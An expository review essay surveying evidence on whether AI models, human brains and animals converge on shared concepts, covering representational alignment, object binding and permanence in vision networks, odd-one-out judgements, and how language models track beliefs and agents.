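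Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continued the original trend. Alignment levelled off when they measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, though the trend partly continued on measures closer to ordinary text prediction. They held the vision model fixed in each comparison, so the result doesn't show what would happen if both kinds of model improved together.

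### Attributes as a possible explanation

Two models could give a thing the same neighbours at different distances if they learn the same attributes but weight them differently. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, describe a representation as a weighted sum of a few attributes, such as "animal" and "furry", plus noise. A thing has the same attributes in every model, but the weights vary. A beagle shares many attributes with a poodle and few with a tractor, so two models can give "furry" different weights and still both place the beagle closer to the poodle.

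To test this, they used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-describe a model's activity with a few active features. Models usually shared more neighbours when compared by these features than by their original activity, especially when one model processed images and the other text. One would expect this if the features recover common attributes.

Language models also agreed more about common English words than about rare ones. Bangachev and colleagues attribute this to sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a word that is four times as common should have about half the noise. The models they studied had at most 4 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths), and sparse autoencoders have known faults, including failure to find a unique set of features. The results support the idea that the models share attributes but don't establish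 which attributes they use.

### Agreement about the question and the answer

If models converge because they capture reality, their representations should be most similar on problems they answer correctly. *Convergence Without Understanding* tested this on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. It covered 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, though most comparisons used only the 14 smaller ones. Average similarity, measured by CKA, was higher on problems that few models solved (0.897) than on problems that most solved (0.830). The two largest models did not change this pattern.

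Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The proposed explanation is that arithmetic has few correct methods, while other questions can be answered in many ways. This fits the view that a task produces convergence only when it allows few solutions.

The study also split each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. On this measure, the models' representations were much more similar when processing the question than when turning it into an answer.

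Shared information also had little effect on the models' answers. A classifier trained on one model's activity was right 66% of the time when predicting whether another model would answer correctly, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant directions from a model's activity changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of its answers, depending on the test. Many neuroscientists use a stricter standard that also requires a representation to have the right effects, and by that standard this is weak evidence of a shared concept of correctness.

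The CKA scores may be misleading because the study did not calibrate them as Gröger and colleagues recommend, and its untrained networks were more alike than its trained ones. Part of the drop after the decision point could come from a change in the effective dimension of the activity. The study also measured activity at the last word of the question, so its results concern processing in later layers, not reasoning that a model writes out.

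### Brains as a test of the hypothesis

If brains also model the underlying world, better language models should match them more closely. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 fMRI studies and concludes that the evidence supports this prediction, although scale and accuracy do not fully explain the match.

The individual results are more mixed than that conclusion suggests. One study found that predictions of brain activity improved with the logarithm of model size. When another compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. A third found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a developing child, matched brain activity nearly as well as models trained on billions. Most of the studies fitted a linear map from the model to the brain, so high-dimensional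 activity may have improved some models' scores, as it may have in the grid-cell comparisons.

Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Brain*, instead compared models trained on electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity at the scalp. They gave 14 models from five families the recordings of six people watching three hours of *The Big Bang Theory*. They judged each model by how well its activity predicted general properties of the EEG signal, such as the strength of its rhythms.

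Better EEG models had representations more similar to those of models from other families, as measured by both shared neighbours and CKA. Waehner and colleagues estimated chance similarity by shifting one recording in time instead of shuffling it, because adjacent moments in a recording resemble each other anyway.

The better EEG models also had higher CKA agreement with language models that received descriptions of the scenes, but they did not consistently share more neighbours with them. This is the reverse of what Gröger and colleagues found for images and text. Waehner and colleagues suggest that sensory detail determines which moments are close neighbours in EEG, while CKA detects a weaker trace of meaning, but they did not test this. The study used only six viewers and one television series, so it is at most weak evidence that the models share any information about meaning.

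### From shared neighbours to shared concepts

Two models can represent exactly the same similarities between things and still sort them into different categories. Suppose six plants are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 metres tall, and both models arrange them by height. Each plant has the same neighbours in both models, but one model could classify plants over 3.5 metres as trees while the other sets the limit at 4.5 metres.

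The outcome is different if the heights are 1, 1.2, 1.4, 6, 6.2 and 6.4 metres. Each plant's two nearest neighbours are then in its own clump, and any cutoff between 1.4 and 6 metres produces the same two groups. Shared neighbours are therefore better evidence for shared categories when things fall into clumps than when they vary continuously.

The natural abstraction hypothesis is consistent with much of the disagreement between vision and language models. If we treat a picture and its caption as the two parts of the world, the presence of a car can be recovered from either, so it approximately meets the redundancy condition for a natural latent. The car's exact pose can usually be recovered only from the picture. The hypothesis therefore gives a reason to expect models to share information that can be recovered from both the picture and the caption, but no reason to expect them to share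 information that can be recovered only from the picture.

Agreement between models also does not establish what their representations are about. Jerry Fodor pointed out that a mental state usually caused by dogs might also occur when someone sees a horse in bad light. Its causes alone do not settle whether it represents dogs or "dogs and badly lit horses". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that alignment scores cannot settle this either. Two models that made the same mistake about horses would agree perfectly. The paper recommends examining how the rest of a system uses the representation, which the experiment on removing information about correctness was meant to do.

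### Learning from human data

The vision and language models in these comparisons learned mostly from material that people made. People chose what to photograph, and they wrote in words that already sort the world into dogs, cars and trees. Koepke and colleagues say overlapping internet data would make us expect broad agreement. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often set out to build systems that think like people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. The models may therefore agree because they absorbed people's concepts, whether or not the structure of the world favours those concepts.

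Research on colour partly answers this objection. Huh and colleagues derived one arrangement of colours from how often colours appear together in small photographs, and others from language models. All were similar to the arrangement that people perceive. The photographs contained no words, so vocabulary alone can't explain the match. But cameras record colour in a form designed for human eyes. The result also concerns distances between colours rather than the categories people group them into, and languages differ in where they place the boundary between green and blue.

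A defender could also say that people's concepts are themselves natural abstractions, so models would learn the same concepts without human data. This may be true, but agreement between models trained on human data can't show it, because we would expect the same agreement either way. Models trained on data that doesn't already reflect human concepts are more informative. The EEG models come closer to this, since nobody sorts brain signals into concepts before recording them, but their agreement tracked general properties of the signal, not categories of things.

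The source of the agreement may matter less for Wentworth's practical purpose, because an AI system that learned the concept of a tree from people could be as easy to direct as one that discovered it independently. But if the agreement comes from human data, it gives no reason to expect the same concept in a system that learned from something else.

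## Object concepts in people and in trained networks

An object concept lets a system pick out one bounded thing that persists over time, such as a particular cow, and sort it into a kind, such as cow or animal. A system can have either ability without the other. An image classifier might label every part of a herd "cow" without separating the animals, and a person can track an unfamiliar gadget as it moves across a table without knowing what it is. Similarity scores for whole representations combine the two abilities, but other experiments test them separately, often by comparison with people's judgements.

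### What infants expect of objects

Human infants seem to pick out objects well before they can name any. Psychologists test this with the violation-of-expectation method, in which they show an infant two similar events, one physically impossible, and measure how long the infant looks at each. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back towards a box behind it. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the space where the hidden box stood, which suggests that they expected the box to still be there. In an earlier experiment by Philip Kellman and Spelke, four-month-olds watched a rod with its middle hidden behind a block. They treated the two visible ends as one object when the ends moved together, but not when the rod stayed still.

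Spelke and others attribute such findings to core knowledge, a set of innate or early-developing systems for objects, number, agents and a few other basic matters. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, note that researchers have documented similar expectations in other primates, marine mammals, crows and chicks. If these expectations evolved separately, they would be a striking case of convergence on concepts, but some of these animals may have inherited them from a common ancestor.

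Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, turn the infant research into four principles that a machine can be tested on:

- Permanence: objects go on existing when they are out of sight.
- Immutability: they keep their shape and structure.
- Continuity: they move smoothly through space and time.
- Solidity: they can't pass through one another.

### Which patches belong to the same object

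A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of small square patches. To pick out an object, it has to represent which patches go together, a task known as binding. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) looks for this information with a probe, a small classifier that reads a trained network's activity without changing the network. The probe takes the activity of two patches, x and y, and computes a score from the products of their features, xᵀWy + b. It learns W and b from photographs in which people have outlined the objects.

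Most pairs of patches belong to different objects, so always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The probe reached 90.2% on DINOv2, making about 64% fewer errors than that baseline. It reached 84.2% on a network trained with labels, 82.9% on CLIP, which is trained to match pictures with captions, and only 76.3% on a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by filling in missing pixels. The four networks have nearly the same architecture, so the differences must come mostly from training. When Li and colleagues shuffled the binding signal among the patches of DINOv2, a standard score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%.

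The figure of 90% is flattering, however, because two random patches of the same object are usually close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's answer depends on the distance d between two patches of one object, and found that a simple curve fits it well:

P(same object) = a e^(−d/λ) + c

In one set of photographs, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 for patches more than fifteen apart. The part that depends on distance shrinks to 37% of its size about every 5.5 patches (the length λ). The constant c, about 0.43, seems to reflect the category more than the individual. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes.

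*Objects as Addresses* (2026) removes both shortcuts. It compares pairs of patches from one individual with pairs from two individuals of the same category, matched for distance and direction. The score is the chance that a same-individual pair ranks above a different-individual pair, so guessing gives 0.5. Across eight vision transformers, direct similarity between patches scored only 0.55 to 0.63. The best comparisons based on attention, the mechanism by which each patch gathers information from others, scored 0.62 to 0.81. Even the MAE's attention separated the two kinds of pairs to some extent, so the earlier probe may have understated what the MAE represents.

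The attention patterns also suggest how the networks distinguish individual animals. In some parts of the network, all the patches of one animal gather information from a common region of the image, which the paper calls their address. When the researchers pasted identical copies of a zebra into a scene, each copy had its own address. When they moved one copy, its address moved with it, while the other copy's address hardly changed. Since the copies looked the same, the network was separating them by location.

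*I Walk the Line* (2026) provides the closest link between low-level features and objects. It studied continuity, the tendency to see a smoothly continuing line as part of one thing, and traced part of binding to attention units, mostly in early layers, that follow continuity in artificial images. Continuity is the kind of dependence between neighbouring edges that sparse coding does not remove and that object concepts would have to use. But an MAE's binding is weak even though its training photographs are also full of continuous outlines. Whether a network uses edges to bind objects seems to depend on what its training rewards.

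### Objects that go out of sight

Video makes it possible to test persistence. V-JEPA is a network that learns by predicting its own internal representations of the hidden parts of a video, instead of their pixels. Garrido and colleagues showed it pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, and counted a pair as correct if the impossible clip produced the larger prediction error. V-JEPA was correct on 98% of pairs in the IntPhys benchmark, and on 66% and 62% in two others. Untrained copies scored close to chance. The researchers concluded that a system can acquire an understanding of objects without innate core knowledge.

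A harder benchmark, IntPhys 2, undercut this conclusion. It presents each scene as four realistic videos, arranged so that an outcome possible in one setting is impossible in the other. For example, a ball can keep rolling straight on an open path, but not if a brick blocks the way. People judged 96% of the videos correctly, while the original V-JEPA fell to 54%. The best model that Bordes and colleagues tested, V-JEPA 2, reached 57.5%, and the best that could discuss videos in words, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 55.6%. The models dated from mid-2025, and later ones may do better.

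Training on video closer to a child's experience did not help. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras that three young children wore on their heads. The model scored 50% on IntPhys 2, compared with 52% for a V-JEPA 2 model trained on more than a million hours. Su and colleagues suspect that children also learn from their own movements, which the videos leave out.

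It is also doubtful that prediction error measures what these benchmarks require. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. The ball then either stopped at platform level or fell past it.

| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
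| Gap | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it. The network's activity did contain a little relevant information, since a simple classifier using it could tell possible events from impossible ones in IntPhys 2 about 58% of the time.

In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested V-JEPA 2 without relying on prediction error. They hid a moving ball and checked whether the network's prediction for the hidden region was closer to its own representation of the scene with the ball or without it. At the moment the ball disappeared, the prediction from one version of the network was closer to the representation with the ball in 92% of scenes. About a quarter of a second later, this was true in none. The network did somewhat better with a stationary ball (41% of scenes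 on average). When the researchers also hid most of the surrounding picture, as in training, its prediction stayed closer to the representation with the moving ball for about 1.1 seconds.

The V-JEPA 2 network has an encoder, which represents what is visible, and a predictor, which fills in the rest. The encoder's activity still revealed what was inside a box 3.5 seconds after it closed, but the predictor did not use this information. After 3,000 steps of extra training on artificial boxes, the predictor's answers about a box's contents went from 5% to 100% correct. Its IntPhys score also rose, from 84.2% to 93.3%, but training without any boxes raised the score too, so a good score on that benchmark is weak evidence of object permanence.

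The theory of natural latents gives a reason to expect a good predictor to have object permanence. When a ball passes behind a wall, the views before and after can serve as the theory's two parts of the world. The ball and its path can be roughly recovered from either view, and they explain most of what the views have in common, so a system that had to predict the later view from the earlier one would benefit from representing them. In the main test, however, the rest of the picture stayed visible, so V-JEPA 2 could fill in the hidden region from its surroundings at the same instant instead of remembering the ball. Xie and Alanwar consider this a plausible explanation for the failure but have not shown that it is the cause, and two of the three versions they tested lost the moving ball just as quickly when most of the surroundings were hidden too. Further training on other videos extended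 the network's memory of a moving ball to between 1.1 and 1.6 seconds, so the failure is better evidence about how V-JEPA 2 was trained than about the hypothesis. Still, V-JEPA 2 is a capable vision network, and it did not acquire object permanence along with whatever it learned about edges and motion.

### The odd-one-out task

Researchers often study how people sort objects into kinds by showing them three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. The task needs no category names, and the third picture determines which similarities matter. For example, a dog and a lizard go together when the third picture is a fern, but the lizard is the odd one out when the third picture is a wolf.

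Researchers can give a network the same test. They compute the similarity between its responses to each pair of pictures, keep the most similar pair and treat the remaining picture as the odd one out. If the similarities are 0.7 for lizard and fern, 0.4 for lizard and dog, and 0.2 for dog and fern, the odd one out is the dog, whereas most people would choose the fern. These numbers are invented, but one standard classifier made this kind of mistake, placing lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

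That example comes from Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which *Nature* published in 2025. They collected judgements from 473 people on three types of triplet. Coarse triplets contain three broadly different things, fine triplets contain things from one category, and boundary triplets test where one category ends and another begins. The table shows how often the networks chose the same picture as the majority of people, which would happen 33% of the time by guessing.

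| Type of triplet | Networks before retraining | Networks after retraining | One person against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Networks can score higher than people here because answers are scored against the majority choice. If 60% of people chose the same picture in each triplet, a network that always chose the majority picture would score 100%, while the average person would score 60%.

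Before retraining, the networks did best at category boundaries, which many of them had learned from labels, and the weakest did barely better than guessing on coarse triplets. Copies of a network trained from different seeds represent the relations between categories fairly similarly, so networks can resemble one another without matching human judgements. Networks trained on Ecoset, a collection of more natural photographs meant to reflect the things people encounter, still matched human judgements very poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the better vision networks.

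The retraining had three steps:

1. Take a strong vision network and fit a linear map to its responses, so that it predicts people's choices on an existing set of triplets.
2. Use this "teacher" to make choices for a huge number of new triplets.
3. Train other networks to reproduce the teacher's choices while staying close to their original weights.

Afterwards, the networks represented pictures of related things more similarly and pictures of unrelated things less similarly, and the networks themselves had become more alike. They also became better at learning a category from one labelled example in 32 of 40 comparisons. A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis can fairly cite that gain, since it suggests that the human hierarchy is useful and not just a human habit. But the networks learned the hierarchy from human judgements rather than through ordinary training, so their agreement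 afterwards is no evidence of independent convergence.

### Visual and semantic dimensions

The choices in this task can also show which properties people and networks rely on. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used 4.7 million human judgements about pictures of 1,854 objects and 20 million choices derived from VGG-16, a widely studied image classifier. For each set, they looked for a small number of dimensions that would predict the choices. They required every object's score on a dimension to be zero or higher, and most scores to be close to zero. They found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

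Two experts then judged what each dimension captured. The human dimensions were mostly semantic, such as being food or being related to technology. Many more of the network's dimensions were visual, such as green, round or stringy, or mixed visual and semantic properties, such as "green and organic". Four other networks showed the same visual bias, and within VGG-16 it was stronger in the earlier layers. The network could classify a thousand kinds of object accurately, so a system can sort things into human categories without representing them as people do.

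Models that learn from language come closer to human object concepts. In 2025 Changde Du and colleagues gave the odd-one-out task to a language model and to a multimodal model that also takes images. The models' choices yielded 66 dimensions, most of them easy to interpret and many of them similar to the human ones. The dimensions also partly matched activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that concepts inferred by language models predict human judgements and align with brain activity, even though the models learned only by predicting text.

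Training on text alone seems to leave gaps in a model's concepts. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people's ratings of 4,442 words with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now very old models. The models' ratings were close to people's on aspects such as emotion, but less so on what things feel like or how people move to use them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and the study links the improvement to its training on images.

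### Concept cells, multimodal neurons and texture

Two older findings, one in people and one in a trained network, often come up in arguments about shared concepts. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from single neurons in patients who had electrodes implanted to locate the source of their epilepsy. One neuron responded to photographs of the actor Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. Neurons like this became known as concept cells. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI found comparable units in CLIP, including one that responded to photographs of a person dressed as Spider-Man, to comic-book drawings of the character and to the word "spider".

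CLIP's units do resemble human concept cells, but CLIP learned from pictures that people had captioned, so its training data already linked faces to names. The units also play a different role, which makes them less alike when we compare their effects as well as their responses. When the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod, whereas a person who reads the label still sees an apple.

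Texture bias is the usual counterexample. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people or networks chose one of the two categories, people chose by shape about 96% of the time and ResNet-50, a standard classifier, about 22%. AlexNet also favoured texture. After the researchers retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random artworks, which made texture useless as a clue, it chose shape 81% of the time. Model size and training data also matter. In 2023 a Google vision transformer with 22 billion parameters chose shape 87% of the time, so texture bias is no longer general to vision networks.

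A network that recognises objects by texture may not have missed a natural abstraction. If the parts of the world are patches of one photograph, almost any patch of an elephant's side shows the texture of its skin, but only patches along the outline show much of its shape, so texture satisfies redundancy better. Shape is more useful to a system that has to grasp things, avoid them or recognise them in the dark. As with the atoms of a dog, what counts as a natural abstraction under the theory depends on how someone divides up the world.

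### Do early circuits explain object concepts?

None of these studies replaced a network's early filters to see whether its object concepts survived. The evidence about the filters' role is therefore indirect, but most of it counts against inferring shared concepts from similar circuits. AlexNet has Gabor-like filters in its first layer, as the visual cortex does, but it classified the cat with elephant skin differently from people. No one could have predicted this difference from the filters alone.

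Unlike VGG-16, a language model trained only on text has no receptive fields for light and dark. Yet its judgements about objects are closer to ours than VGG-16's are in at least one respect, because they rely more on meaning than on appearance. This shows that a system can acquire much of our way of sorting objects without our visual circuits, but it doesn't establish that the concepts are natural, since the model learned from human writing.

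A defender of the extrapolation could answer that early filters are necessary, if not sufficient, for *visual* object concepts. The work on continuity gives this some support, because a network that could not detect edges could hardly follow an outline. But this is not enough to support the extrapolation, because edge detectors occur both in systems that sort by shape and in systems that sort by texture. Finding them in a new system is therefore little evidence of how it will sort.

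The rise in shape bias from 22% to 87% is better evidence for shared concepts, because it concerns how networks sort objects. It suggests that larger networks trained on more data sort objects more as people do. This is not a clean test, though, because the 22-billion-parameter network learned from billions of images labelled with human categories.

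## The concept of an agent

People distinguish agents, which act in pursuit of goals, from objects that merely move. A dog walking across a slope is an agent, while a rock rolling down it is not. People see agents readily. In the 1940s, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a short film of moving geometric shapes, and most viewers described characters who chased and fought one another.

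The shapes had no faces or limbs, so the impression came from their movement. In *When shapes are more than shapes*, Torabian and Grossman (2023) review the main cues. A shape looks alive if it starts moving without a push, changes speed by itself or turns to avoid a barrier. Where a shape points also matters. When arrows moved at random but kept pointing at a target, viewers saw them as hunting it.

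### Why different minds might share the concept

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called one way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. The observer treats a thing as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants.

Representing an animal by its goal can save a lot of memory. Suppose an animal lives on a grid of 64 squares and can step in four directions. Recording which way it goes from every square takes 2 bits per square, or 128 bits. Recording which square it is trying to reach takes only 6 bits. The observer also needs the general rule that animals take short routes to their goals, but can learn this rule once and apply it to every animal. If a wall appears, the observer can still use the goal to predict the animal's new route, even though the 128-bit record is out of date.

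A goal can also come close to being a natural latent. Suppose a fox heads for the same pond on Monday and Tuesday from different starting points, and take its movements on each day as the two parts of the world. An observer can roughly infer the pond's location from either path, and once they know it, Monday's path adds little information about Tuesday's. But this example covers only one fox and one goal, and the concept of an agent also requires a boundary between things that have goals and things that don't.

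Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly will stop the water, but it is not an agent because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. They argue that a definition based only on how compactly a goal summarises behaviour could wrongly include the rock.

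The main example is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right. It goes the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way 25%. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The table shows how the better choice changes with the conditions.

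| | Chance of cheese after choosing left | Chance of cheese after choosing right |
|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 30% | 70% |
| Cheese on the left 90% of the time | 70% | 30% |
| Mouse slips 75% of the time | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that learns about either change will switch to the left, which makes it an agent, unlike a clockwork toy that always heads right.

Thermostats are harder to classify. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues conclude that the process of training an AI system by reward is an agent, while the finished system generally isn't if it can no longer learn.

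Whether something is an agent depends partly on where the observer draws its boundaries, just as a dog's natural latents depend on how someone divides the dog into parts. Two observers could therefore agree that mice are agents and rocks are not, but disagree about thermostats.

### Infants, apes and monkeys

Some young animals seem to apply a test much like this definition. In one experiment that Torabian and Grossman describe, infant chimpanzees watched a rectangle curve round a barrier to reach a circle. After the experimenter removed the barrier, the chimpanzees looked longer when the rectangle still took the curved path than when it went straight, which suggests that they expected it to adapt its path. Psychologists first developed the task for human infants.

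The evidence from monkeys is mixed. Rhesus monkeys looked longest at animations in which shapes seemed to pursue goals, but the effect disappeared once researchers accounted for how much the shapes moved. They did better with a human actor. When the actor touched a container with his elbow while his hands were full, the monkeys looked at that container as if he wanted what was inside, but they didn't when his hands were free.

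Animals that distinguish helping from hindering can also differ in which they prefer. Three-month-old humans look more at a shape that helps another than at one that hinders it, while bonobos prefer the one that hinders.

These findings are evidence that the concept doesn't depend on language. They are weaker evidence of independent convergence, because humans, apes and monkeys may have inherited the ability from a common ancestor.

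### Brain regions and belief neurons

Predicting what an agent will do often requires knowing what it believes. The standard test of whether someone can track another's beliefs is the false-belief task. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Someone who understands Sally's belief will expect her to look in the basket when she returns. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others theory of mind.

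Brain imaging links this ability to several regions. A meta-analysis, *Relational vs representational social cognitive processing*, found consistent activity in the temporo-parietal junction (TPJ), where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, among other areas, when people represented others' beliefs. Another region, the posterior superior temporal sulcus (pSTS), responds when people watch others interact.

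*Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain* (Malik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two models with brain scans of 25 adults watching animated shapes cooperate or compete. One model, SIMPLE, proposes goals and a relationship for the shapes, simulates the resulting movements and compares them with the video. The other, SocialGNN, classifies the interaction from visual information such as position, speed and contact, and has no representation of goals or beliefs. In the right hemisphere, each model explained part of the responses in both the pSTS and the TPJ that the other did not. This counts against a simple division in which the pSTS detects interactions and the TPJ then works out the goals behind them. It also means that a network's match with these regions doesn't show that the network represents goals.

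Recordings from single neurons give more specific evidence. Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021), in *Single-neuronal predictions of others’ beliefs in humans*, recorded 212 neurons in the frontal lobes of 11 people who listened to short stories. In one story, you and Tom see a jar on a table, Tom leaves, and you move the jar to a cupboard. The activity of 49 neurons distinguished others' true beliefs from false ones, and their combined activity did so with 78% accuracy. Accuracy was 72% when the participant answered correctly and 56% when the participant answered wrongly.

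Jamali and colleagues tested whether these neurons simply signalled that something was out of date, using stories about physical records, such as a photograph of the jar taken before it moved. A decoder trained to tell true beliefs from false ones scored 50%, no better than chance, when distinguishing accurate records from outdated ones. It also failed on the participants' own imagined beliefs. The neurons therefore seem to represent other people's beliefs in particular, though 212 neurons are a tiny sample, and the electrodes may have been partly outside the regions that imaging studies associate with theory of mind.

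### How language models track beliefs

Language models can solve many false-belief tasks, and researchers have begun to find out how. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. Suppose Bob pours beer and then Carla pours coffee, and the question is what Carla believes her container holds. In their account, the model, Llama-3-70B, answers in two main steps:

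1. It labels each character, container and drink by order of appearance, and stores the labels of a matching set together. When the question arrives, it uses the labels for Carla and her container to retrieve the label "second drink".
2. It uses that label to look back through the story and retrieve the word "coffee".

They tested this by copying activity from a second story, in which Carla comes first and pours tea. Copying from a late layer changed the answer to "tea", because the model had already retrieved the word. Copying from a middle layer changed the answer to "beer", because the model received the label "first drink" and applied it to the original story. "Beer" is the wrong answer to both stories, so the result is good evidence that the model uses the label to look up the drink, as they claim. If the story mentions whether one character can see the other, the model uses that information,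 through a separate mechanism, to update what the observing character believes.

None of this shows that the mechanism is specific to beliefs. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compares how the model Qwen2.5-14B handles three kinds of problem. In the first, a character misses a change. In the second, a photograph was taken before the change. In the third, computer code either saves a copy of a list, which stays the same when the original changes, or only gives the original a second name.

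The same attention units in the middle layers mattered for all three kinds of problem. Their effects on belief problems correlated with their effects on code problems at 0.87 and on photograph problems at 0.76. The researchers then measured how these units' activity differed between outdated and up-to-date cases, and added that difference while the model answered questions about beliefs. The difference taken from belief problems shifted the model's preference towards the other answer by 20.9 units, compared with 23.2 for the one from photographs and 15.6 for the one from code. Transfer from beliefs to the other problems was weaker, at 68% of the full effect for photographs and 36% for code.

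The decoder for human belief neurons failed on outdated photographs, whereas the model's units worked on them. People and the model can therefore give the same answers by different means. This evidence isn't conclusive, since other human neurons may track outdated records in general, and Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that the model may also have belief-specific circuits they didn't find. A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis could add that the model's common mechanism for beliefs and photographs represents something more general than belief. Beliefs, photographs and saved copies are all records of an earlier state of the world, so a learner has good reason to treat them alike. However, a learner that has the concept of a record could still lack the concept of an agent.

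Success on simple stories also doesn't guarantee success on altered ones. Sahin and colleagues cite an experiment in which Melanie Sclar and others selected stories for their difficulty, with characters who enter, leave, talk and move objects. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% and Llama-3.1-70B's to 0%. Both models are now old, and adults sometimes fail on altered versions too. Smaller models show a similar weakness. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), every model in two families did best when the character knew as much as the reader, because the model could then answer correctly by reporting where the object really was.

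### Why the extrapolation is weaker than for objects

Edge detectors are at least an ingredient of visual object concepts, but nobody has found a low-level circuit that plays a comparable role for agents. The best candidates are detectors of lifelike movement. *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)* reviews human imaging studies that found responses to such movement in parts of the pSTS and several other areas. But detecting lifelike movement is different from recognising agents. The randomly moving arrows look like hunters even though they have no goals. A company that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent under the causal definition, but it has no movement to detect.

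A 2025 *Nature* paper on interacting mice and interacting AI agents may show circuit-level convergence in social behaviour. In UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*, the neurobiologist Weizhe Hong describes the neural mechanisms in the two as remarkably similar and suggests they reflect a principle common to all intelligent systems. That is a broad conclusion to draw from two kinds of system. Two dancers' brains would also show related activity, since they hear the same music and respond to each other's steps. Such activity can be similar in mice and AI systems even if neither has a concept of its partner as an agent.

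The brain may also have specialised mechanisms for social perception that ordinary networks lack. *Neural selectivity for social interactions in the infant brain* found that infants' responses to people interacting did not overlap with their responses to a single moving body. Networks that are good at recognising objects don't automatically acquire the ability to recognise social interactions. According to *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025), vision networks differ markedly from humans in judging whether two people are facing each other or interacting.

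*Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026) reports that SIMPLE, the goal-inferring model, matches people's judgements of animated shapes better than networks that go straight from visual patterns to an answer. But SIMPLE's designers built the concept of a goal into it, so its success can't show that a learner would form that concept unaided. Language models also had help, because they learned from text in which people constantly explain behaviour by beliefs and desires.

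### Could prediction alone produce the concept?

A defender can reply that none of this help is necessary, because any learner that lives among agents has to predict them, and attributing goals and beliefs to them is the most efficient way to do it. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) offers some support. It describes a network that learned only by observing agents in simple grid worlds and passed a version of the Sally-Anne test. However, the network was designed specifically to model other agents.

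A more recent experiment removed that design. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a cooking game in which two players prepare and serve soup. The networks were rewarded only for progress with the soup and saw no human text. Partners differed in how fast they could do each of the two jobs, and the network could choose which job its partner did. A simple classifier could read the partner's speeds from the network's memory, and it did so more accurately as the game went on. When the network had no control over its partner, its memory contained much less of this information, even though it played with the same variety of partners.

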